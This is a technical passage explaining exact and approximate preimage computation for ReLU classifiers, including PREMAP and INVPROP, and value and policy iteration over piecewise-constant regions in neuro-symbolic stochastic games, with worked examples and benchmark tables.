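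Matoba and Fleuret measured how often this happens by dividing each of three inputs into equal intervals and counting the cubes whose eight corners did not all have the same advisory. With 40 intervals per input, 5.1% of the cubes were mixed, and with 200, 1.0% were. But the finer grid has 8 million cubes instead of 64,000, so the number of mixed cubes rises from about 3,300 to about 80,000. Comparing corners also underestimates the problem, as the width-2 grid showed.

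In general, halving the width of the cells roughly halves the share of the space in mixed cells, but it doubles the number of cells for each input, so the pedestrian classifier, with four inputs, needs 16 times as many. Dividing the space along the network's own borders avoids mixed cells altogether, and large areas with a single label need few pieces.

This advantage depends on how long it takes to find the borders. If finding a preimage takes much longer than checking a cell, the grid may be faster. Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that finding a preimage takes about as much computation as a single verification query, but had not proved it.

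### Computing exact preimages

Matoba and Fleuret's algorithm works backwards from the label, one layer at a time. Suppose a linear layer turns x into Wx + a, and we want the inputs whose outputs y satisfy Ay ≤ b. Substituting Wx + a for y gives

AWx ≤ b − Aa

which is again a set of linear inequalities. The preimage of a polytope under a linear layer is therefore a polytope.

A ReLU layer with n units requires a separate case for each of its 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. In each case, the algorithm adds the inequalities that define the pattern, then replaces each active unit's output with its input and each inactive unit's output with zero. This gives up to 2ⁿ polytopes, and the algorithm carries each one back through the preceding layers.

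For the example, let z₁ = x − 1 and z₂ = x − 3 be the inputs to the two ReLUs. The label "far" requires relu(z₁) − 3 relu(z₂) > 1. The four cases are:

- Both off: the condition becomes 0 > 1, which is impossible.
- Only the second on: it becomes −3z₂ > 1, which is impossible because z₂ is not negative.
- Only the first on: it becomes z₁ > 1 with z₂ ≤ 0, so 2 < x ≤ 3.
- Both on: it becomes z₁ − 3z₂ > 1 with z₂ ≥ 0, so 3 ≤ x < 3.5.

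The two possible cases together give (2, 3.5), as before.

The number of cases grows quickly. Two hidden layers of 10 units have 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. Most patterns are impossible if the network has few inputs. In a single hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along one flat border, and n such borders divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 20 units, this allows 21 pieces with one input, 211 with two and 6,196 with four. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur. Further layers can divide each piece again.

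Adding a second agent or object also multiplies the number of pieces. In the parking game, the same network labels each car's position separately, so if its preimages consist of k polytopes for one car, there are k² combinations for two.

Even small networks have taken a long time to invert exactly. Zhang and colleagues ran the exact method on a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The method took about 52 to 53 minutes per label and found between 7 and 20 polytopes. For aircraft networks with 21 hidden units, it took an average of 106 minutes and found 131 polytopes. There were few polytopes, but the method had to rule out the impossible activation patterns because it did not know them in advance. It could not handle control networks with two layers of 64 units.

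The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) notes that computing the preimage exactly takes time exponential in the number of neurons. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out that even computing provable bounds is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula.

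### Approximation from inside and outside

An under-approximation of a preimage contains only states that have the label, but may miss some of them. An over-approximation contains every state that has the label, but may also include states that don't. The coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the exact preimage, so it is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation.

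The main technique is linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a straight line below it and another above it. Suppose the input z to a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Combining these lines through all the layers gives one linear function that is never above the network's score and another that is never below it. Where the lower function is positive, the label is certain. Where the upper function is not positive, the label is impossible.

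On the interval from 0 to 4, we can bound the example's first ReLU below by x − 1 and its second above by x/4. This gives g(x) ≥ x/4 − 2. This lower bound is negative on the whole interval, so the method cannot prove that any state is "far". We can also bound the first ReLU above by 3x/4 and the second below by 0, which gives g(x) ≤ 3x/4 − 1, so only states above 4/3 can be "far".

Splitting the interval improves the bounds, because many units are always on or always off within a smaller piece and need no relaxation. Below 2, the second ReLU is always off, and the upper bound becomes x/2 − 1, which rules out "far" there. Above 2, the first ReLU is always on. Bounding the second below by x − 3 then gives g(x) ≤ 7 − 2x, which rules out "far" from 3.5 upwards. Splitting again at 3 makes both bounds exact.

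| Splits | Proven "far" | Possibly "far" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | (4/3, 4] |
| At 2 | Nowhere | [2, 3.5) |
| At 2 and 3 | (2, 3.5) | (2, 3.5) |

After one split, the over-approximation is exact except for a single point, while the under-approximation is still empty. Under-approximation is usually harder on real networks too. Zhang and colleagues explain that the edges of each piece help confine an over-approximation, whereas an under-approximation must satisfy stricter constraints.

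The PREMAP tool automates this process. It repeatedly selects the piece with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the true preimage, splits it, and adjusts the values of α to improve the bounds. It can split on either an input's range or whether a ReLU is on or off. Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, because one split can determine whether many ReLUs are on or off. Splitting on ReLUs scales better when there are hundreds of inputs.

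PREMAP runs the network on random samples to decide where to split and to estimate the coverage it reports. The samples do not affect the proof that each polytope lies inside or outside the preimage, so the user can stop at any time and keep a valid approximation.

The following results from 2024 use input splitting. For the first two rows, the target coverage was 0.9 from inside and 1.1 from outside. The last three rows are for control networks, whose labels are actions instead of percepts, but the computation is the same. For those rows, the targets were 0.75 and 1.25, and the table gives the largest set of inputs tested.

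| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 2 | 1 of 20 units | 0.95 with 4 polytopes in 1.1 s | 1.08 with 4 in 1.1 s |
| Aircraft advisories | 4, one held fixed | 1 of 21 units | 0.91 with 15 in 10.8 s | 1.04 with 1 in 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 0.76 with 66 in 31 s | 1.25 with 22 in 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 2 of 64 units | 0.75 with 97 in 76 s | 1.25 with 90 in 72 s |
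| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 2 of 256 units | 0.75 with 677 in 590 s | 1.24 with 43 in 42 s |

On the parking network, giving up about 5% of each preimage cut the time from nearly an hour to about a second. For the network that guides an aircraft back to its leader, the number of splits rises sharply as the target coverage approaches 1.

INVPROP, the method from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), tightens the relaxation by also using the condition on the output. Suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(x + 1) for x between −2 and 2, and we want the inputs whose output is at most 1.02. From the input range alone, we know only that the first ReLU receives a value between −2 and 2. But for positive x the output is 2x + 1, so the output condition limits x to at most 0.01. Within that range the first ReLU is active only when x is between 0 and 0.01, so its relaxation is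 nearly exact.

This reasoning assumes that the output condition holds, so it produces over-approximations. We can get an under-approximation by over-approximating the preimages of all the other labels and keeping the states that remain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, INVPROP was slightly faster and tighter than PREMAP at over-approximating the parking preimages, but did much worse on larger networks. For the aircraft rejoining its leader, INVPROP reached an over-approximation of 1.88 after six minutes, while PREMAP reached a tighter 1.23 in nine seconds.

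*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor to PREMAP. The new version chooses which ReLU to split by how much looseness its relaxation causes, and uses each split to tighten the bounds in earlier layers as well as later ones. In a comparison using only ReLU splits and a ten-minute limit, the old version covered 27% of the pole-balancing network's preimage from inside before time ran out, while the new one covered 78% in 21 seconds. For the spacecraft, the old version covered 49% by the time limit and the new one covered 75% in 30 seconds.

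The aircraft rejoining its leader remained difficult. The old version proved nothing from inside in ten minutes, and the new one reached 47%. But Zhang and colleagues had already reached 75% for the same range of inputs by splitting the inputs, in about three minutes on different hardware. Splitting inputs, the older method, may therefore still be the better choice for the low-dimensional states in most neuro-symbolic games. The new version's main gain is on image networks. When a small patch of a traffic sign could take any colours, it reached its target from inside in 70% of cases for a convolutional network, up from 36%.

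Marzari and colleagues give up certainty so that their method can scale. It trains a collection of randomised decision trees to propose regions with the desired label, then refines those regions by sampling. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, only a small fraction of a region has the wrong label. The proof of a game value based on such regions would no longer cover every state.

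### What an approximation does to a later guarantee

Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and a player receives 10 if the percept is "far" and 0 otherwise. The exact expected payoff is 10 × 1.5/4 = 3.75. Before any splits, the empty under-approximation gives a lower limit of 0, and the over-approximation (4/3, 4] gives an upper limit of 6.67. After the split at 2, the upper limit falls to 3.75 but the lower limit is still 0.

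If the player instead loses 10 for "far", the over-approximation guarantees a loss of at most 6.67, while the under-approximation would understate the loss. The safe choice therefore depends on whether the label helps or harms the player.

Proving that at least a certain share of states has a label requires an under-approximation. Zhang and colleagues considered encounters in which one aircraft is climbing while another, below it, is descending, so the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". They proved in 5.6 seconds that the network gives this advisory for at least 90% of these states.

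Together, an over-approximation and an under-approximation divide the states into three groups: those that certainly have the label, those that certainly do not, and those still undecided. Björklund and colleagues did this for an outlier-detection network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units. An earlier analysis with INVPROP had certified only outliers. By adding an under-approximation, they could also certify points as normal. A strip between the two groups remained undecided.

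In a game, a label can affect the available actions, the agent's memory and the rewards, so it may be good for a player in one state and bad in another. A safe way to handle an undecided state is to allow every label that the over-approximations permit there. Letting the opponent choose among those labels gives a lower bound on the maximising player's value, and letting the maximising player choose gives an upper bound. Both bounds are valid because the real network's label is always one of the options.

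The algorithms of Yan and colleagues instead need one percept per region. They allow the partition to be "extracted (or approximated) offline" from the network. Guessing the percepts in undecided regions slightly changes the perception function, so the algorithms solve a different game, and their bounds apply to that game. Even if the undecided volume is small, the error can still be large, because an opponent who gains from a wrong percept can steer play towards the regions where it occurs.

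Approximation also affects what a player infers from a percept. Suppose the analysis has proved "near" only for [0, 1.9], and the player treats this as the whole preimage. A player at 3.7 who observes "near" then wrongly concludes that the distance is at most 1.9. To avoid ruling out the true state, the player needs an over-approximation of the preimage. But the player may then give weight to states that would have produced a different percept, and averaging over them may make a plan look better or worse than it is.

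We can find the label of any single state by running the network. An algorithm that tracks a belief as a finite list of exact points can therefore label each point without the preimage. It needs the preimage when it assigns one value to a whole region, because no finite number of runs can show that every state in the region has the same label.

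## Computing the value when every player can see the state

As in the basic model, both players see the full state. In a finite game, value iteration keeps a table with one row per state and solves one matrix game per row. A neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game (NS-CSG) has infinitely many states, so Yan and colleagues use one row per region of states instead. This works if all the states in a region have exactly the same matrix game. The network's borders give an initial division into regions, which must be divided further to account for the players' moves.

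### What the model has to satisfy

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Perception: for each pair of local states, the perception function is piecewise constant. A ReLU classifier with a fixed tie-breaking rule satisfies this.
- Rewards: the reward for each joint action is piecewise constant.
- Transitions: for each joint action, we can pull any finite division of the environment states back to another finite division, each piece of which moves as a whole into a single region of the original.

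Any piecewise linear movement with finitely many pieces satisfies the transition assumption, such as moving a car 0.5 in some direction. Other continuous movements can violate it. For example, if the environment moves x to 2 + x·sin(1/x), and 0 to 2, the movement is continuous but crosses the border at 2 infinitely often as x approaches 0, so the states that land above 2 form infinitely many separate intervals.

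The reward assumption excludes a penalty proportional to the distance between two cars, but a modeller can approximate such a penalty with a piecewise-constant function. If the approximation is within η of the true reward everywhere, the expected discounted reward of any pair of strategies changes by at most η/(1 − β), and so does the value of the game. With β = 0.6 and η = 10, the value changes by at most 25.

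The regions must also be Borel sets, which are the sets we can build from boxes by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Polytopes are Borel sets, and so is practically any set an engineer would write down. We need this condition because probabilities are not defined for every conceivable set of states. A function is Borel measurable if, for every number c, the states where it is at least c form a Borel set. Strategies must satisfy the same kind of condition.

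### The value exists

The lower value of a state is the most the maximising player can guarantee there, and the upper value is the lowest limit the minimising player can impose on what the maximiser gets. The game has a value if the two are equal in every state. Some infinite games have no value. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, neither can guarantee better than an almost certain loss, because the opponent can always name a larger number.

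In an NS-CSG, each player has finitely many actions, which rules out that example. Yan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the value exists and is a bounded, Borel measurable function of the state. They do this by showing that every NS-CSG meets the conditions of Kumar and Shiau's 1981 theorem for games with general state spaces. The same theory shows that stationary strategies are enough to achieve the value.

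They also prove that the value is the unique fixed point of the minimax operator T, which maps a function V to a new function TV by applying the finite-game backup to every state at once. The contraction argument for finite games still applies because it does not depend on the number of states. Bertsekas (2021) sets it out for arbitrary state spaces in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*. Repeated backups therefore converge to the value from any bounded, measurable starting function.

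This is not yet an algorithm, because a computer cannot store an arbitrary function on a continuous space.

### Why the values stay piecewise constant

A piecewise constant function is easy to store as a list of regions with one number each. Yan and colleagues prove a closure theorem as their central result, showing that if V is piecewise constant, then so is TV.

This is because, for any given joint action, the transition assumption lets us cut the state space into finitely many pieces so that the action leads from every state in a piece to the same regions of V. We can also choose the pieces so that all states in a piece share the same local states and percepts. The probabilities of the next local states depend only on these and on the actions, so they are constant on each piece. The expected value of the next state is therefore the same for every state in the piece.

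We then make the corresponding cuts for every other joint action, add the borders of the reward regions, and intersect everything. There are finitely many joint actions, so we get finitely many regions. Within each region, the players have the same available actions and the matrix game has the same entries. A matrix game has only one value, so TV is constant on the region. The states in a region also share their optimal action probabilities, so we can store a strategy the same way.

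The theorem covers every function that value iteration produces, but the limit need not be piecewise constant. Consider a game in which the players' choices have no effect. The state x lies between 0 and 1. In each round, x doubles, and if it was at least 1/2 before doubling, it then falls by 1. The reward is 1 when x is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5. The value is then exactly 2x, because 2x satisfies the fixed-point equation in both cases:

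- If x is below 1/2, then 0 + 0.5 · 2(2x) = 2x.
- If x is at least 1/2, then 1 + 0.5 · 2(2x − 1) = 2x.

If value iteration starts from zero, the first backup gives a step function with two regions, the second gives one with four, and each further backup doubles the number. After ten backups the function has 1,024 regions and is within 0.002 of the true value, 2x. No step function with finitely many regions equals 2x, so value iteration can only approximate it, and each halving of the error doubles the number of regions.

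### The algorithm

The value iteration algorithm of Yan and colleagues works as follows:

1. Divide the state space along the borders of the percepts and the rewards, and set the value to 0 everywhere.
2. Take each region of this initial division, each joint action, and each region of the current value function that the action can reach from there. Compute the part of the first region that moves into the second. Then intersect all these parts.
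3. Pick one state in each resulting region, solve the matrix game there with a linear program, and assign the result to the whole region.
4. Compare the new value function with the previous one. Stop if the difference is at most a chosen threshold ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 needs only one state from each region because every state in a region gives the same matrix game. Step 2 is needed because two states with the same percept can move to states with different percepts.

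If the regions are polytopes and the environment moves linearly, step 2 is simple algebra. Suppose a polytope φ consists of the states x with

wₖ · x + bₖ ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, ℓ

and the environment moves x to f(x) = Dx + c, where D is a matrix and c a vector. As with a linear layer of a network, substituting Dx + c for x gives the preimage:

f⁻¹(φ) = {x : (Dᵀwₖ) · x + (bₖ + wₖ · c) ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, ℓ}

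The preimage of a region has the same number of inequalities as the region itself. Suppose the state consists of a car's position p and speed v, and each round adds v to p and subtracts 1 from v. The region p ≤ 10 has the preimage p + v ≤ 10, so a vertical border becomes a slanted one. To intersect two polytopes, we combine their lists of inequalities, and a linear program can check whether any state satisfies them all. If the movement has several cases, such as staying put at the edge of the square, we treat each case separately.

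### A game on a line

The obstacle classifier from the previous section gives a game that we can solve by hand. The state x is a distance from 0 to 4 metres, and the network outputs "far" on (2, 3.5) and "near" everywhere else. In each round, the two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. Matching choices increase x by 1 and differing choices decrease it by 1, but x stays the same if the move would take it outside [0, 4]. The maximising player receives 1 in every state with the percept "far" and 0 in the others, and β = 0.5.

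Every matrix game in this example has rows (a, b) and (b, a), where a is the payoff if the choices match and b the payoff if they differ. Its value is (a + b)/2, so a backup takes the form

Vₖ₊₁(x) = r(x) + ¼ · [Vₖ(x after moving up) + Vₖ(x after moving down)]

Starting from V₀ = 0, the first backup gives V₁ equal to the reward, which is 1 on (2, 3.5) and 0 elsewhere. V₁ has the same three regions as the network.

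For the second backup, we find the states from which each move leads to the "far" region. Moving up leads there from (1, 2.5) and from (3, 3.5), where x does not change. Moving down leads there from (3, 4]. Together with the network's own borders, this gives cuts at 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

| Region | Reward | V₁ after moving up | V₁ after moving down | a | b | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
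| (1, 2] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| [2.5, 3] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| [3.5, 4] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Three regions have become six. The percept "far" now covers three different values, because the states it groups together have different futures. (The published algorithm does not merge neighbouring regions with equal values, so it makes these cuts one iteration earlier.)

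The third backup produces eight regions, one of which is the single point 0. Moving up from 0 leads to exactly 1, where V₂ is 0, but moving up from any point just above 0 leads to a point just above 1, where V₂ is 0.25. A program that ignored borders would miss this difference.

The cutting soon stops in this game, unlike in the doubling game. Moves of exactly 1 never change the digits after the decimal point, so a game that starts at 3.2 can only visit 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2. It only matters whether these digits are zero, between 0 and 0.5, or at least 0.5, so there are at most 13 regions, made up of the five whole numbers and eight intervals between them. The exact value is therefore piecewise constant, and we can find it by solving a few linear equations. The values at 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2 are 1/7, 3/7, 11/7 and 13/7, respectively.

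### The parking experiment

Yan and colleagues tested a Python prototype on the parking game with β = 0.6 and ε = 10⁻⁶. It stopped after 46 iterations, which took 3,825 seconds (about 64 minutes). For each of the two spots red could have chosen, the final division was the product of two 8-by-8 grids, one for each car, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions per spot and 8,192 in total.

This experiment used the linear classifier, whose borders are the straight lines of the 4-by-4 grid. Yan and colleagues computed the exact preimages of the neural classifier for the same game, but reported no game values with that classifier. The result therefore demonstrates the region-based algorithm but does not show how long it would take with a trained network.

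The straight borders also fit the cars' movements unusually well. A car moves 0.5 at a time and each cell has sides of length 1, so a car moving up enters the next cell if it starts in the upper half of its cell, and otherwise stays in the same cell. Moves up and down therefore divide each cell along its horizontal midline, and moves left and right divide it along its vertical midline. The resulting squares have sides of length 0.5, and every move takes a whole square onto another square, so no further cuts are needed apart from special cases on the borders.

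If the cars moved 0.3 at a time, the cuts would eventually fall on every multiple of 0.1. Each car would have up to 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares, so each chosen spot would have up to 2.56 million combinations instead of 4,096. With an irrational step length, the cutting might never stop.

With the neural classifier and steps of 0.5, the division would still be finite, because a car can reach only 64 positions from any starting point. But each small square would contain a shifted copy of the network's borders from every other small square. If these copies cut each square into 10 pieces, there would be 640 regions per car and 409,600 combinations for each chosen spot, 100 times as many as in the experiment. If the running time grew in proportion, the computation would take more than four days.

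The computed values generally rise as red gets closer to its chosen spot, but some moves look odd. In one small square near the top left, red drives left, away from its spot. Yan and colleagues explain in the July 2024 version of their paper that blue is closer to the spot, so staying away avoids a crash and gives red time to switch to the other spot. In an earlier version, they wrote that a crash was unavoidable and that red did better to delay it because of discounting. With β = 0.6, delaying a crash by one round reduces the penalty from 1,000 to 600. The algorithm proves how much a strategy is worth but does not explain its moves, so both explanations are the researchers' interpretations.

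### When to stop

Yan and colleagues warn that, for two separate reasons, stopping when the difference falls below ε does not guarantee a result within ε of the true value.

Small changes can add up. If the last backup changed the value function by at most d anywhere, later changes can total up to βd/(1 − β), the same stopping bound as for finite games. For β = 0.6, the bound is 1.5d, so a difference of 10⁻⁶ would guarantee an error of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. For β = 0.99, it is 99d.

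The other reason is that the algorithm may underestimate the difference. The regions can change from one iteration to the next, and Yan and colleagues suggest evaluating both functions at a finite set of points and taking the largest difference. The bound above requires the largest difference over all states, which the sample points may miss.

In the game on a line, comparing V₁ and V₂ only at sampled points can make a program underestimate the error. V₁ and V₂ agree exactly at 0, 1 and 3, so a program that sampled only these points would measure a difference of zero and stop. But the true value on (3, 3.5) is 13/7, or about 1.857, while V₂ is 1.5 there, so the error is about 0.357. Sampling all five whole numbers gives a difference of 0.25. With β = 0.5 the bound equals d, so the program would report an error of at most 0.25, which is still too small.

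Both functions are piecewise constant, so we can find the largest difference exactly. We intersect the regions of the old function with those of the new one, discard the empty intersections, and compare the two values on each remaining region. In the example, the largest difference is 0.5, on (3, 3.5). The true value must therefore be within 0.5 of V₂ everywhere, and it is. This check uses the same polytope operations as the rest of the algorithm and gives an interval proven to contain the true value.

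We can often get a tighter interval by running value iteration twice, once from a lower bound on the value and once from an upper bound. Rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1, so the value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Iterating from 0 gives lower bounds that never fall, and iterating from 2 gives upper bounds that never rise. After two backups, the lower bound is V₂ and the upper bound is V₂ + 0.5. On (3, 3.5), the value is therefore between 1.5 and 2, whereas the stopping bound gives an interval from 1 to 2.

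In the parking experiment, the number of iterations is enough to bound the error. Rewards lie between −1,000 and 1,000, so the initial guess of zero was wrong by at most 1,000/(1 − 0.6) = 2,500. Each backup multiplies the error by at most 0.6, so after 46 backups the error was at most 2,500 × 0.6⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The result was therefore accurate to well within ε, provided that the program handled the regions correctly and solved the matrix games exactly.

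Numerical solvers do not solve the matrix games exactly. If each computed value is off by at most e, the errors add up to at most e/(1 − β) over any number of backups, or 2.5e for β = 0.6. A rigorous guarantee has to include this term.

A strategy computed from an accurate value function can be less accurate than the function itself. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, prove a bound for finite games that also covers strategies. If a backup changes V by at most d and both players adopt the strategies that solve its matrix games, neither player can gain more than 2βd/(1 − β) by switching to another strategy. The underlying contraction argument also works for regions. With β = 0.6 and a true largest change in V of 10⁻⁶, neither car could gain more than 3 × 10⁻⁶.

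### Policy iteration

Value iteration is slow when β is close to 1. For Markov decision processes, policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds. It alternates between evaluation, which computes the exact value of each state under the current strategy, and improvement, which picks the best action in each state given those values.

A game has two strategies to evaluate. In 1966, Hoffman and Karp proposed fixing one player's strategy and computing the opponent's best reply. This converges, but each evaluation requires solving a Markov decision process. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed fixing both strategies, so each evaluation only requires solving a system of linear equations. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) reports that Van der Wal found this naive method faster in practice than value iteration. However, the method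 can cycle forever without converging.

*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) gives a small example. With the signs reversed so that the row player maximises, the game has a single state that matters, with worth V and the following matrix:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 + 0.75V | 6 + 0.25V |
| Second row | 2 + 0.75V | 1 + 0.75V |

Suppose the players start with the first row and first column. If they play these forever, V = 3 + 0.75V, so V = 12. Putting V = 12 into the matrix gives rows (12, 9) and (11, 10), where the best choices are the second row and second column. Playing those forever gives V = 1 + 0.75V, so V = 4. With V = 4, the rows are (6, 7) and (5, 4), and the best choices are the first row and first column again. The method therefore alternates between 12 and 4 and never reaches the true value of 8. Value iteration from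 zero gives 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73 and 7.93, and approaches 8.

Bertsekas explains the failure by noting that the naive method is a form of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly following a tangent line. In the example, a backup turns V into 3 + 0.75V if V is below 6, into 6 + 0.25V if V is between 6 and 10, and into 1 + 0.75V if V is above 10. The slope falls and then rises again, so the graph is neither convex nor concave. The tangent at 12 leads to 4, and the tangent at 4 leads back to 12. With only one player, the graph bends in only one direction, and Newton's method converges.

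Filar and Tolwinski tried to repair the method in 1991 by shortening its steps so that a measure of the error falls every time. Badger and colleagues found a gap in the convergence proof and constructed a three-state game in which no step length satisfies the rule, so the algorithm searches for one forever. Their own method accepts the result of a naive evaluation only if it reduces the error enough, either immediately or after a few corrective backups, and otherwise performs an ordinary backup. On games with 200 to 1,000 states, it took a median of 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration.

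A continuous state space causes another problem. When several strategies are equally good in a state, the improvement step can pick any of them. If its choices vary without any pattern between neighbouring states, the resulting strategy may not be measurable, and the next evaluation may produce a function that is not measurable either. No finite list of regions could describe such a function, and the convergence theory would no longer apply to it.

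The policy iteration algorithm of Yan and colleagues adapts a scheme that Bertsekas designed to prevent the oscillation. It splits each round into two turns. Player 1, the maximiser, first commits to a probability distribution u over its actions. Player 2 then responds, knowing u but not which action player 1 will draw from it. The split leaves the game's value unchanged, because a minimax strategy guarantees player 1 that value even when player 2 knows the probabilities.

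In the matrix game from the first section, a pedestrian who knows the car's probability p of braking does best to cross when p is below 5/6 and to wait when it is above. The car's payoff as a function of p is therefore two straight lines that meet at a peak of −5/3, the value of the game.

The algorithm stores a strategy for each player (σ₁ and σ₂) and four functions. J₁ and V₁ depend on the state s, while J₂ and V₂ depend on both s and u. A constant γ, strictly between 1 and 1/β, spreads the discounting over the two turns.

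| Operation | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Evaluate player 1 | J₁(s) = (1/γ) · min{J₂(s, u), V₂(s, u)}, where u = σ₁(s) |
| Improve player 1 | V₁(s) = the largest value of (1/γ) · min{J₂(s, u), V₂(s, u)} over all u; the best u becomes σ₁(s) |
| Evaluate player 2 | J₂(s, u) = the expected payoff when σ₂ replies to u and the next state is worth γ · max{J₁, V₁} |
| Improve player 2 | V₂(s, u) = the smallest such payoff over all replies to u; the best reply becomes σ₂(s, u) |

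The maximum and minimum in these formulas limit the influence of bad strategies. If player 1 has a poor strategy, J₁ tends to be low, and the maximum uses V₁ instead. If player 2 has a poor strategy, J₂ tends to be high, and the minimum uses V₂. V₁ and V₂ change only in the improvement steps.

Yan and colleagues prove that, for any pair of strategies, the four operations together form a contraction whose factor is the larger of 1/γ and γβ, and that γV₁ equals the true value at its fixed point, whichever strategies the players currently have. Changing strategies therefore does not move the target, whereas in the oscillating example it moved the target from 12 to 4 and back. γV₁ converges to the true value if the algorithm performs each operation infinitely often, in any order. The contraction factor is smallest when γ = 1/√β, where it equals √β, or about 0.77 for β = 0.6.

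To keep everything measurable, the algorithm chooses one solution for each region instead of one for each state. V₁, J₁ and σ₁ then remain piecewise constant. Within each region, V₂ and J₂ do not depend on the state and are piecewise linear in u, like the two lines in the pedestrian example. The reply σ₂ is piecewise constant in u, like the switch from crossing to waiting at 5/6. A second closure theorem shows that all four operations preserve these forms, so finitely many vectors are enough to store the result.

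According to Yan and colleagues, each iteration of their policy iteration algorithm takes less computation because it does not solve matrix games or Markov decision processes. However, they implemented only value iteration, and they note that policy iteration is harder to implement because it requires a distributed, asynchronous framework. Improving player 1's strategy also still requires maximising a piecewise linear function over all probability distributions, which can be as hard as solving the linear program for a matrix game. It is therefore unclear how much time the algorithm would save.

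Some games allow a simpler alternative to the alternating scheme. Once the division into regions stops changing, as it did in the parking experiment, the regions form a finite game with the same values. The parking game reduces to about 8,192 states, so a fast method for finite games, such as the one by Badger and colleagues, could then solve it. The alternating scheme is of most interest for games like the doubling example, where new regions keep appearing.

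## Hidden states and the limits of exact solution

Value iteration over regions requires both players to know the exact state, because each state then has its own matrix game. A player who observes only the label "near" doesn't know which of those games it is in, so it must choose one distribution over actions for all the "near" states, weighting the states by its belief. Value iteration must therefore assign a value to every belief instead of every state.

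### A finite handle on an infinite-dimensional belief

A belief over n hidden states takes n − 1 numbers to describe, since the last probability follows from the others. No finite list of probabilities is enough to describe every belief over an interval. Suppose we divide [0, 2] into ten pieces and record the probability of each. The list does not show how the probability is spread within a piece, which may matter later if a move carries only part of that piece across a border.

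We can still store the payoff of a plan. An α-function gives, for each state, the payoff of one fixed plan, and the plan's worth under a belief b is the average

⟨α, b⟩ = ∫ α(x) b(x) dx

If α is piecewise constant, this integral is a finite sum of the value on each region times the probability of that region. Nothing else about the belief affects this plan's value.

In the game on a line from the previous section, matching choices move x up by 1, differing choices move it down by 1, the reward is 1 in "far" states, and β = 0.5. If the maximising player mixes heads and tails evenly for two stages, x moves up or down with probability 1/2 each, whatever the opponent does. The expected payoff is the current reward plus a quarter of the sum of the rewards at x + 1 and x − 1. This equals the second iterate, V₂, so V₂ is the α-function of this plan.

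Suppose the player observes "near" and holds a uniform belief over all "near" states, which have a total length of 2.5. The table also includes two plans for a version without an opponent, where the player directly chooses to move up or down.

| "Near" region | Probability | Even mix | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2] | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [3.5, 4] | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
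| Average | | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The even mix gives the player an expected payoff of 0.15. A fifth of the belief lies on [3.5, 4], the piece that the network misclassifies, and that piece contributes 0.05, or a third of the total. Assuming that "near" always means a distance of at most 2 would give 0.125. The opponent can prevent the player from getting more than 0.15 by also mixing evenly, so 0.15 is the value of the two-stage game under this belief. The coarse label does not reduce the player's expected payoff in this game, because the even mix is optimal in every state.

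Without the opponent, the best plan depends on the player's belief. Let q be the probability that the belief assigns to [3.5, 4], with the rest spread evenly over [0, 2]. Moving up is worth 0.25(1 − q) and moving down is worth 0.5q. The player takes the better of the two, so its value is a V-shaped function of q, with a minimum of 1/6 at q = 1/3, where both moves are worth the same.

In general, a set Γ of α-functions defines the value function

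V(b) = the largest ⟨α, b⟩ over all α in Γ

Each average is linear in b, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In their paper on the single-agent model, Yan and colleagues call such functions "piecewise linear and convex under piecewise constant α-functions", or P-PWLC.

### Why the form survives a backup

For a single agent, a plan for k + 1 rounds consists of an action a and, for each observation o that might follow, a plan for the remaining k rounds with α-function αₒ. An observation here is the agent's new local state and percept. The new plan's payoff from state s is

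α′(s) = R_a(s) + β · Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · αₒ(s′)

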